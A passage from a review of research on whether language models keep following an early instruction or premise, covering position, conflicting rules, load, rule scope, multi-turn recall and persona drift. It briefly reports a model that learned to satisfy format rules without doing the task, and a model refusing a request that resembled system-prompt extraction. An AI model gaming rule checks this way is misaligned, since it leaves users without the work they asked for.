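*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one task, sentences were cut from a report and the model had to fill each blank from a list of sentences. The instructions normally came after the report, so the early blanks were furthest from them. Moving the instructions to just after the opening section, or to the middle, raised accuracy for the blanks nearby and lowered it for those further away. Models had also tended to leave early blanks unfilled, and they did so less often when the instructions were closer.

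This is evidence that distance matters, but not evidence against putting an instruction early. In the normal layout, the model did worse on early blanks because the instruction came late, and moving it earlier helped. For the questionnaire, this suggests that moving the heading from the top to the end could help some items and hurt others. The task was also very hard, with an average accuracy of 21%. Part of the effect came from blanks the model skipped, which is different from answering an item as if the heading weren't there.

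McMillan's study of coding agents varied the position of a rule more precisely. The rule about opening each function with a comment was in a configuration file that the agent read at the start of each session. One set of tests placed the rule at different points in a 250-line file, and another kept it at the top while making the file longer. Each condition had 50 sessions, most with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

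| Line of the rule in a 250-line file | Functions with the comment | Length of the file, rule at the top | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% | 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 63 | 63.2% | 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% | 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 187 | 64.0% | 500 lines | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% | | |

Neither position nor length had a statistically detectable effect. For length, McMillan has positive evidence of little or no effect, since the data were about ten times as likely if length made no difference as under the alternative he tested. For position, he only failed to find an effect. The observed difference between the first and last positions was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of 5.9 points either way, so a true difference of nearly 12 points would still fit the data. McMillan therefore goes too far when he takes the margin to rule out effects larger than about 6 points.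 A difference of nearly 12 points would favour the top of the file, though, which is the opposite of what the claim about early positions predicts.

The file is also a small part of what the agent reads. The agent then opens source files, writes code and reads tool output, all of which comes between the rule and the next function. Moving the rule by 248 lines changes its place among the other rules much more than its distance from the agent's later work. That distance grows during the session, and the odds of including the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, a model that complied 80% of the time on its first function would comply about 64% of the time on its fifteenth.

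The trend varied widely between tasks. The odds fell by 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5% when it reworked a sidebar, but showed no overall trend when it added a login system. Much of the decline came early. Among sessions that missed a comment, the first miss typically came at the fourth function. The trend was in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger code base. But McMillan noticed it only after looking at the data, and he says it should be replicated before anyone treats it as established. The study also can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the agent's own output. By the tenth function, there is more text after the rule, and there may also be several functions without the comment for the agent to imitate.

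Together with LongIns, these results narrow the claim that long prompts hurt performance. Adding hundreds of lines of other project guidance to a rules file did not visibly reduce a 2026 model's compliance, but compliance fell as the agent did more work. This suggests that a prompt's content matters more than its length. A heading over forty questions is more like the working session than the padded rules file, because tasks and answers build up after it.

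*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares instructions placed in the system prompt, in the user's message, in the tool layer, or repeated, but it doesn't measure how many tokens lie between an instruction and the point where it applies. It tests whether agents follow instructions about method, such as opening fifty files one at a time instead of in a batch. It reports that the content of the instruction explained 35.8% of the variance in compliance and its placement explained 8.9%. Compliance was 26% for instructions in the tool layer.

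The four-to-one ratio is also hard to interpret. A factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the researcher varies it, and Shin varied the wording widely, from a neutral request to "check these files" to an outright ban on reading them in a batch. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0% compliance under the neutral wording to 100% under the ban. The figure for wording also appears in the account of a 240-session experiment that varied wording but not placement, which was tested in a separate 192-session experiment. If the two percentages come from different experiments, their ratio means little. At most, the study shows that a clear prohibition can matter more than its placement, in models that were already a year or more old when the study appeared.

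There is little evidence that recent models follow a condition less well when it appears early in the prompt. *BAMBOO* and *LongIns* support that claim most strongly, but they tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the effect depended on the model. In the one recent study that moved a standing rule through a file, the rule worked at least as well at the top as anywhere else.

### When a later line contradicts an earlier one

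Conflicting instructions are a separate problem, because a model may retain the early one and still follow the late one. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, wrote 1,080 scenarios whose instructions no single reply could satisfy. One instruction might ask for field names like "firstName" and another for names like "first_name", and a program checked which the reply used. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only the order, the type of message, the label that named its source, and whether the two instructions shared a message. They tested 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters. Most ran both with and without written reasoning, which gave 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting and nearly 1.9 million replies.

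Putting both lines in the same message strongly favored the first. In all 26 combinations, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When each line had its own message, that share dropped by 20 to 61 points in every combination, to between 23% and 63%, and the later line had the larger share in 16 of the 26.

Across messages, the outcome also depended on the model family. In tests that put user messages, tool results and saved notes in every order, Qwen 3 models followed the later instruction 69–89% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 60–81%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models 51–58%. Qwen 3 models followed the later instruction less often when both instructions came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that models may treat an instruction after the task as a correction to it.

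The Qwen models usually didn't follow the early line when a later line conflicted with it, even if the early line was in the system prompt. Qwen 3 followed it in only 6–17% of conflicts and Qwen 3.5 in 12–42%, while the two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%. Training may explain the difference, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above user messages, but the model families also differ in other ways.

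Most of these instructions were a single line with little text around them. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also embedded the instructions in realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. With this added text, the early operator line won 15 to 30 percentage points less often in gpt-oss. In the Qwen models, it won more often in some cases and less often in others. Realistic text can therefore weaken an early instruction, but the results don't show that the later one generally wins.

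This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who puts the heading and all forty questions in one message. If a stray phrase in item 20 contradicts the heading, these models tend to favor the heading because it comes earlier. A contradiction is more dangerous if she sends the questions in later messages. The comparison is loose, because an item seldom contradicts a premise as directly as one naming rule contradicts another. The conflicting lines were also close together, so the study provides little evidence about distance.

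### When early material has the advantage

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) seems, from its title, to contradict any claim that early text fades. Chattaraj and Raj showed models a long list that repeatedly changed the values of 46 categories. "Visual art" might start as impressionism, become baroque and then change many more times, with updates to the other categories in between. At the end, they asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. The list was the same for both questions, and each category had between 3 and 300 values.

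With three values per category, the 39 models averaged about 94% both when asked for the first value and when asked for the latest. With 300, they recalled the first value 25% of the time and the latest 3%. Over the whole range, every model did better on first values than on latest ones. Psychologists call it retroactive interference when new material disrupts the recall of old material, and proactive interference when old material disrupts the recall of new. In comparable experiments, people usually show more retroactive interference, whereas the models showed more proactive interference.

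Distance can't explain this, because the first values are the furthest from the question. The task is hard because hundreds of entries share a label and the model has to pick one by its place in the order. When models got the latest value wrong, they gave another value from the same category 56% of the time. Each update also changes the latest value but leaves the first unchanged. Chattaraj and Raj suspect that attention favors early text because every later token can draw on it, but they didn't examine the models' internals to check.

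The result favours early material in tasks where later entries compete with an earlier one for the same label. A heading that the researcher states once and never changes has no such competitors. If anything, the study suggests that models recall an original statement better than its replacements, but early text can still be lost. Recall of the first value fell from 96% with 50 values per category to 73% with 100 and 46% with 200. The study measures only whether models recall a value, not whether they apply it.

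The danger is greater when a premise changes partway through. Suppose the researcher adds a line before item 21: "From here on, assume the company has told nobody." A model that gives more weight to the original statement would keep answering as if the customers knew. The model in the *StateWise* test made a similar error when it kept applying constraints that the user had withdrawn. Laddha and colleagues' results for two lines in one message suggest the same tendency.

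The problem varies by model. OpenAI's o1 recalled every first value even at 300 but was among the worst at recalling the latest. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both, scoring 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones out of about 188. Larger models recalled first values better, but size made no clear difference to how well they recalled the latest. Among current models, then, the rule that a later instruction wins holds for some families when the instructions arrive in separate messages, but for none of the models that Laddha and colleagues tested when they arrive in the same message.

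## Do other instructions and tasks weaken a condition?

Load is the number of things a response has to do at once. It grows with added tasks, such as more questions, and with added rules, such as "answer in one word" or "don't name any employees". Neutral filler lengthens a prompt without adding load, but added tasks and rules increase both, so a study of load has to keep the extra length small or account for it. Most prompts in the main studies are short enough that distance should matter little. However, these studies test format rules, required words and demands about content, but none tests a premise.

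### Adding a task to a format rule

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to do something later, such as passing on a message when a colleague arrives. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for a similar ability in language models. The study took 90 prompts from IFEval, a public set of writing requests with rules that a program can check. One of them asks for an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal added a second task to each prompt and checked whether the response still followed the rule. In another version, the prompt stated the rule under a heading that called it important and ended with a reminder to follow it. Over more than 8,000 prompts, the percentage of responses that followed the rule was:

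| Added task | o4-mini, plain | o4-mini, reminder | DeepSeek-V3.1, plain | DeepSeek-V3.1, reminder | Llama-3.3-70B, plain | Llama-3.3-70B, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | – | 89.3 | – | 88.9 | – |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 93.3 | 83.0 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 92.2 | 86.2 | 93.3 |
| One maths problem | 83.6 | 94.8 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 81.9 | 90.0 |
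| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 95.6 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 92.6 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 70.4 | 98.1 |
| News article to summarise | 77.5 | 98.4 | 78.9 | 100.0 | 86.8 | 100.0 |

In the plain version, compliance fell in all 18 comparisons, by 1.1 to 19.5 points (the abstract gives 2–21%). With the reminder, compliance was between 90% and 100%. Mittal concludes that models forget rules under load and that making a rule more prominent restores compliance.

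The size of the drops is less certain than the table suggests. The largest drop, for o4-mini with five maths problems, isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The five-problem percentages appear to come from only 54 responses per model, compared with 270 for the baseline. Those 270 come from three runs of the same 90 prompts, but Mittal's margins of error treat them as independent, so the margins are probably too narrow. DeepSeek also followed the rule more often with three maths problems than with one, so more tasks didn't always mean more failures.

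The plain version also has a problem of scope, because the rule belongs to the original writing task and the prompt often leaves it unclear whether the rule covers the added task too. One prompt asks for a rap song that finishes with "Peace!" with no words after it, then asks for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and went on to the summary. The program marked this as a failure because the whole response didn't end with "Peace!". Another prompt asks for exactly three names for a dog, in bullet points, and then poses a maths problem. o4-mini listed three names but also used bullet points for its arithmetic, so the program counted seven bullet points. A careful human reader might accept both responses. Other failures are harder to excuse. DeepSeek obeyed "Do not use commas in your response" while rewriting a sentence, then used two commas in its arithmetic.

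Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. By Mittal's descriptions, 169 of them followed the rule in one part but not in another. The model may have lost the rule when it changed tasks, or it may have taken the rule to cover only the first task. Rules about how a response ends had some of the largest drops, which fits the second explanation, because any task added after the song puts text after the song's ending. The questionnaire would have the same ambiguity if the researcher wrote her premise into item 1 instead of a heading.

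### What the reminder changed

The reminder version also dropped the original writing task. The plain prompt contains two tasks, writing an article in capitals and answering a trivia question, while the reminder prompt contains the rule about capitals and only the trivia question. With only one task, the rule's scope is clear. The responses are also shorter, averaging 317 tokens with one maths problem, compared with 624 in the plain version, so the model has fewer chances to break a rule. Any of these changes could have raised compliance, and Mittal acknowledges that the study didn't test them separately. They could also explain why compliance with the reminder was often higher than in the original prompts with no added task.

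A smaller experiment in the same study isolates the reminder's effect better. Each prompt asked for a short text under one, two, three or five rules, together with zero, one or three maths problems. Half of the prompts ended with the reminder, and this was the only planned difference. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, compared with gains of 12.7 to 17.7 points in the main experiment. Llama already followed every rule 92% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but the other two started at about 77%. Compliance fell in some combinations of rules and maths problems, once from 70% to 40%, though each combination had only about ten prompts. Most of the gain in the main experiment therefore probably came from the other changes to the prompt.

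This smaller experiment also gives some evidence that adding tasks in itself makes models less likely to follow every rule. o4-mini followed all five rules in 55% of responses when there were no maths problems and in 32.5% when there were three. If the model followed or broke each rule independently, these figures would mean about 89% and 80% compliance per rule. Llama's rate of following all five rules fell from 95% to 75%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65%. The effect is modest and appears in two of the three models, with each figure based on about twenty prompts.

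The rules seemed to hurt the added tasks too. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 6 to 10 points lower when a prompt also contained a format rule. Some of this drop may be a scoring error. If a response didn't use the expected wording, the scoring program took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, which would often be wrong in a response written in capitals. o4-mini's accuracy was 27% on three maths problems with a rule, compared with 93% on a single problem without one. But it was higher, at 54%, on five problems, which a heavier load can't explain.

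### Hundreds of instructions at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, kept to one task and increased the number of rules. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words, with a separate instruction for each word. They tested 20 models, with five runs at each number of instructions. The percentage of words that six of them included was:

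| Model | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns as the number of instructions grows. The two best models, which both reason in writing before they answer, stayed near 100% up to about 150 instructions and then declined. Models such as GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and models such as GPT-4o fell quickly and then levelled off. These averages can hide large differences between runs. Llama 4 Maverick included an average of 27.7% of the 500 words over five runs, but the standard deviation was 40.4 points, which could result, for example,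 from four runs near 10% and one near 100%.

They also tested whether order mattered by dividing the error rate for the last third of the list by the rate for the first third. This ratio tended to peak at around 150 to 200 instructions, where models missed later instructions more often, and then to settle between 1.0 and 1.5 as models began to miss instructions throughout the list. GPT-4.1 mini missed late instructions 3.4 times as often as early ones at 100 instructions, and 1.6 times as often at 500. With fewer instructions, the ratio is unreliable for good models because they make so few errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of 0.17 at 100 instructions comes from about eight errors in five runs. Where the ratio is most reliable, models followed early instructions more often than late ones.

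The models made two kinds of error. A model told to include "accountability" might omit the word or write "accountable" instead. Writing "accountable" shows that the instruction clearly influenced the text, even though the model didn't fully follow it. Omissions made up a larger share of the errors as the number of instructions grew. At 500 instructions, o3 omitted about six words for each one it altered, and Llama 4 Scout omitted 35.

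Some of these omissions may be due more to the length of the report than to forgetting. At 500 instructions, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list. IFScale also differs from the questionnaire because each of its 500 instructions requires one word somewhere in the report, while the heading is a single instruction that the model has to apply repeatedly. The results are most relevant if the researcher surrounds her heading with dozens of other rules.

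Newer models appear to cope with far more instructions. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, describes a re-run of IFScale with 2026 models. It reports that models now start to lose track at close to 2,000 instructions, up from 200–300 a year earlier. The results in *Prompt Design at Scale* are much less encouraging. The study gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, none of them produced any response that followed every rule.

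The two results are compatible because they were scored differently. IFScale scores each instruction separately, whereas the zero at 80 rules comes from a strict score, like FramingQA's, that treats any miss as complete failure. The rules in *Prompt Design at Scale* were also harder to combine. They included word limits, forbidden words, exact openings and endings, and set numbers of paragraphs, while IFScale only requires words to be included.

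### Rules that get in each other's way

Compliance can also fall when no rule has been lost but the rules are hard to satisfy together. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy tested this in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) with 538 questions. They gave each question ten format rules in random order, avoiding known contradictions, then removed rules at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of the rules when there were two and 66% when there were ten. Mixtral-8x7B, the weakest of the five models, fell from 56% to 39%. These figures count each rule separately, so the decline isn't due to a score that requires a response to follow every rule.

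Elder and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a rule's position in the list and how often models followed it. This fits with IFScale, where early instructions had little advantage until the lists grew. Neither study found that models generally followed early rules less often than later ones.

Elder and colleagues attribute part of the decline to "soft conflicts", which are pairs of rules that are difficult but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and not repeating any. To measure these, they gave a model each pair on its own and counted how often it broke at least one of the two rules. They combined the results for all the pairs in a set into a conflict score, which averaged 0.24 for sets of two rules and 2.03 for sets of ten.

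The score rises because larger sets contain more pairs of rules, and the average pair was no harder in them. Each rule's score adds up its conflicts with every other rule in the set, which means one partner in a set of two and nine in a set of ten. Divided by the number of partners, the score stays between 0.22 and 0.24 for every set size. A rule that models often break on its own would also raise the score, even if it conflicted with no other rule.

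Comparing sets of the same size is more informative. Among sets of ten rules, those with higher conflict scores had lower compliance. The correlation was −0.37 after the model rewrote its response to fix broken rules. Conflict scores therefore account for about 14% of the variation in compliance, and some of that may reflect rules that are difficult by themselves. Elder and colleagues accept that the number of rules probably has its own effect.

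A premise can also be in soft conflict with another instruction. Suppose the researcher adds "Judge each case only on the facts it states" below her heading. Dana's question doesn't state that the customers know about the fault, so a model could reasonably take the new rule as a reason to ignore the heading. If its answers changed, the reason would be that these two instructions are hard to reconcile, not that there are more instructions.

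### Rules for one section and rules for the whole response

A premise beside one item applies to fewer items than a heading over forty of them. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compares how current models follow rules with narrow and wide scope. Its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks, each asking for a document on a given topic. In most of them, the prompt includes an outline and attaches each rule to one section. For example, a section on the history of the ice hockey world championships has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The other tasks have no outline, and every rule applies to the whole response. A program checks rules about language, capitals and word counts, while a judge model checks content, tables and lists.

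The table shows average scores out of 1 for nine of the 17 models. The last column shows how a section's score changed when the rest of the document gained rules but the section kept the same number. The document gained rules in three steps, from its lightest version to its heaviest.

| Model | Rules for one section | Rules for the whole response | Change per step of rules added elsewhere, in points |
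|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 | −1.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | −5.5 |

Rules elsewhere in the document made little difference to the strongest models, as long as each rule had its own place. Over all three steps, GPT-5.5 would lose about 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.8 just over one, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano would lose about 16.

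All the models in the table except GPT-5 nano scored lower on rules for the whole response, even though those tasks contained far fewer rules. Goldstein and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of task by density, their term for the number of rules that apply to a single scope. Ten rules for the whole response all constrain the same text, but ten section rules may be spread over five sections, two in each. GPT-5.5's drop from 0.96 to 0.71 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of widening a rule's scope.

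When Goldstein and colleagues compared tasks with at most ten rules in total, every model in the comparison except Qwen3.8 still scored significantly lower on the global tasks. The total number of rules therefore doesn't explain the difference, but their density could, because global rules still have more chances to conflict with each other. The layout also differed, with section rules appearing as bullet points under the name of their section and global rules in running prose.

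Errors by the judge model probably don't explain the gap. Goldstein and colleagues had people label 305 of its decisions, and they accepted 227 of the responses. The judge accepted 266 when it saw only the relevant passage and 292 when it saw the full prompt and response. Greater leniency towards long texts would tend to raise scores on global tasks, but those scores were lower.

Training can improve performance on both section rules and global rules. Goldstein and colleagues also released LIFT-Train, a set of 34,258 similar tasks, and used it to train several open models. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.69 on section rules and 0.60 on global ones. Training on section rules alone raised its global score to about 0.81, and training on global rules alone raised its section score to about 0.80. Training on both raised the scores further, to 0.92 for section rules and 0.90 for global ones.

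These gains may not extend to other kinds of instruction. Training on LIFT-Train nearly doubled Qwen2.5-7B's LIFT-Bench score, from 0.42 to 0.82, but raised its scores on two outside benchmarks by less than one point each. Training the same model on IFTrain, an older dataset that rewards following rules and largely ignores content, cut its typical response from 114 words to 18, as the model learned to satisfy the rules without doing the task.

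In the questionnaire, the heading is like a global rule, and a premise that applies only to item 12 is like a section rule. If frontier models treat premises as they treat the rules in LIFT-Bench, the researcher can give item 12 its own premise with little risk of affecting the answer to item 13. But good results on such local premises wouldn't be evidence that the model will apply the heading to all forty items. Repeating the heading beside every item would turn one global condition into forty local ones, but it would also make the prompt longer.

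The global rules in LIFT-Bench come in groups and all constrain the same text. The heading has one advantage over them, because it may be the only condition in the prompt apart from a request for yes-or-no answers. None of these studies kept a single premise fixed while increasing the number of questions under it, so they can't show how much forty questions would weaken the heading.

They do give her a reason to score each slot separately, because a single lapse can make a whole response count as a failure. For example, a response with one lower-case word fails the rule "use only capital letters".

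## Does the model forget the condition or stop applying it?

Scoring each slot shows where the verdicts go wrong, but not whether the model has forgotten the heading or stopped applying it. Asking the model to restate the heading before it judges item 31 would remind it of the premise. If it were asked afterwards, its context would already contain a possibly inconsistent verdict, which could affect its answer. Zhu and Yuan avoid both problems by copying the conversation.

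### Two questions from the same point

In Zhu and Yuan's benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, a conversation opens with one rule and continues with related requests that never repeat it. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, they split the conversation into two copies. In one, the user makes the next request, and a judge model decides whether the response is acceptable. In the other, the user asks the model to list the instructions currently in force. Neither copy contains the other's question, so the recall test can't affect the response to the request.

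For each pair of copies, let b be 1 if the model follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be 1 if it restates the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Over N pairs, the two one-sided measures are:

Recalled but violated = (number of pairs with r = 1 and b = 0) ÷ N

Followed but not recalled = (number of pairs with r = 0 and b = 1) ÷ N

Both kinds occurred when the rule was to end every response with its exact word count in brackets. GPT-5.4-mini left out the count when answering a question about the weather, although it stated the rule correctly in the other copy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a count but refused to state the rule.

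In a small audit of 70 responses, ten from each of seven models, Zhu and Yuan scored all four combinations. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Followed the rule | Broke the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated the rule | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Did not restate it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 57 | 13 | 70 |

The models recalled the rule but violated it in 3 of 70 pairs (4.3%) and followed it without recalling it in 10 (14.3%). Recall and behaviour therefore disagreed in 13 pairs. The totals, 50 pairs with the rule recalled and 57 with it followed, differ by only 7 because the two kinds of disagreement partly cancel out. Zhu and Yuan compare each pair before averaging for this reason.

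The researcher could run the same test on her questionnaire. She would make two copies of the prompt with the model's first thirty verdicts, let the model continue to item 31 in one, and ask it about the heading in the other.

### Seven models over twelve turns

The main benchmark has 125 responses per model, 25 at each of the five turns. Zhu and Yuan report the percentage of responses that both follow the rule and properly answer the current request. They call this score retention, but it differs from the ratio defined earlier because they have no arm without the rule.

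| Model | All turns (%) | Turn 3 (%) | Turn 12 (%) | Failures | Failures with the rule recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4 | 96 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0 | 92 | 96 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2 | 92 | 96 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 100 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4 | 92 | 88 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4 | 64 | 54 | 47 | 43 |
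| All seven | 91.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 79 | 70 |

In 70 of the 79 failures, the 88.6% mentioned earlier, the model could still restate the rule. Gemini produced 47 of the failures, but the share was similar without it, at 27 of 32 (84.4%). Zhu and Yuan conclude that the main problem is that the model remembers the rule but no longer acts on it.

The "no longer" in that conclusion is doubtful. The average score fell by less than a point between turns 3 and 12, and without Gemini it rose slightly, from 95.3% to 96.0%. The seven models failed 16 times at turn 3 and 79 times across all five turns, close to the 80 failures that a constant rate would produce. So the benchmark as a whole shows almost no sign of decay over these turns. Gemini may have got worse, but it had already failed more than a third of the time at turn 3. Its 54% at turn 12 is also odd, because 25 pass-or-fail responses can't produce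 that percentage.

After each failure, Zhu and Yuan also restated the rule and told the model to comply. By their percentages, this fully restored compliance in 49 of the 79 cases. In the other 30, the model still did not fully comply with a rule it had just read, so distance from the rule probably doesn't explain all the failures.

Some of the 70 failures counted as drift in the 88.6% figure may not be violations of the rule, because a response also fails if it answers the request badly. The main audit sorts all 79 failures by whether the model recalled the rule and has no separate category for bad answers that obeyed it. In the small audit, 30 of the 70 responses failed by the same standard, and 17 of those 30 had followed the rule.

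The two audits also give different results for recall. In the small audit, the models could restate the rule in only 3 of the 13 cases where they broke it. Claude restated it in one of its ten pairs and Gemini in none, while the other five models restated it in 49 of 50. In the main audit, Claude restated the rule in 10 of its 12 failures and Gemini in 43 of its 47. Claude's refusal in the word-count example suggests one reason for the difference: a request to list all current instructions resembles an attempt to extract a hidden system prompt, so a model may refuse even when it could restate the rule. Asking "How did I ask you to end your answers?" would be less likely to prompt a refusal.

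The main audit tested recall only after failures, and the models could still restate the rule after most of them. Without the recall rate for successes, this doesn't show whether forgetting is linked to failure. If the models could restate the rule after 99% of their successes, forgetting would be strongly linked to failure even though most failures happened without it.

### Up to fifty turns

Longer conversations provide better evidence of decay. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded in all 40 at turn 20 and in 38 at turn 50. GPT-5.4 fell from 37 to 33 and Gemini from 19 to 13. Zhu and Yuan measure the decline from turn 12, which makes it look larger. Comparing from turn 20 is safer, because their turn-12 percentages match those in the main benchmark and, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, aren't possible with 40 scenarios.

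A second check left out Gemini and scored only whether responses followed the rule. It tested six models on 12 scenarios, for a total of 72 responses at each depth. The models followed the rule in 68 responses at turn 12, 69 at turn 30 and 65 at turn 50. In all seven violations at turn 50, the model could restate the rule. GPT-5.4 followed the rule in 11 of 12 scenarios at both turn 12 and turn 50, so its decline in the pilot didn't recur.

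Five of those seven violations involved counting something within the response. A model that tries to state an exact word count, as required, but miscounts has applied the rule badly rather than forgotten it or stopped applying it. It might have made the same mistake in its first response. "Recalled but violated" covers both this case and the case where the model doesn't try to follow the rule. Applying a premise such as the heading requires no counting, so this kind of failure probably matters less in the questionnaire.

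### A stable questionnaire and a fading persona

An assigned persona is closer to a framing condition, because it should shape everything the model writes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) characteristics. A control group had no persona. Each model described its working day over 18 turns to a partner that asked simple, neutral questions.

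At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three language models then rated the conversation so far on the observer's version of the same questionnaire, without seeing the persona instructions. Both versions run from 0 to 36. Over 1,370 conversations, the average scores were:

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
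|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The models' self-reports stayed about the same while the high and moderate personas became less noticeable in the models' writing. Subtracting the scores without a persona gives a rough estimate of each persona's effect. For the high persona, the effect on observers' ratings fell by about a quarter, from 16.1 points to 12.2, while the effect on self-reports barely changed, from 13.3 to 13.1.

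A researcher who relied on the self-report would have concluded that the persona was intact. The model can answer a question such as "Are you easily distracted?" by consulting the persona description, which is still in the context, so the questionnaire works much like a recall test. "What did you do after lunch?" doesn't refer to the persona, so the model has to bring it in unprompted. The control group is further evidence that self-reports don't describe behaviour. Without a persona, the models gave themselves about 15 points, while observers saw almost no sign of ADHD in their writing.

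The questionnaire about the faulty product has the same problem. Its heading directly answers the item "Do the customers know about the fault?" A model could answer that item correctly at slot 38 and still give the wrong advice to Dana, whose question never mentions what the customers know.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for the observers' ratings. The conversation may have drifted to topics that gave the persona less chance to show, and the bland partner gave the model little to react to. The observers may also judge long texts differently from short ones. They agreed less as the conversations grew longer, and their reliability coefficient fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists' ratings closely matched the models', but the psychologists rated 20 self-contained narratives and none of the long conversations in which the decline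 appeared.

On the other hand, the raters saw all the text up to each checkpoint, including the early turns, in which the persona was strongest. If their scores behave like averages over that text, the last six turns alone would score about 11, and the table understates the decline. The decline also varied by model: observers' scores for the high persona fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This pattern is what we would expect if the model could still recall the condition but applied it less and less. Human ratings of the late turns alone would make the case much stronger.

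### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In all the tests so far, the model received the complete condition at the start and only had to keep it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) covers a harder situation, in which the user reveals a task bit by bit. One example is a school maths problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the divided version, the user first asks how long Jay needs and then adds one fact per message, with the melting last.

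The control puts the same pieces into a single prompt as a list. If a model solves the list but fails the conversation, the rewording didn't cause the failure, so the difficulty must come from receiving the pieces over several turns. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was about 90% when the model received the whole task at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. They also report an average loss of 39%, which must be calculated differently, because a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative loss of 28%.

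They ran each task ten times to separate ability from consistency. Aptitude is the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, close to the model's best. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

Unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

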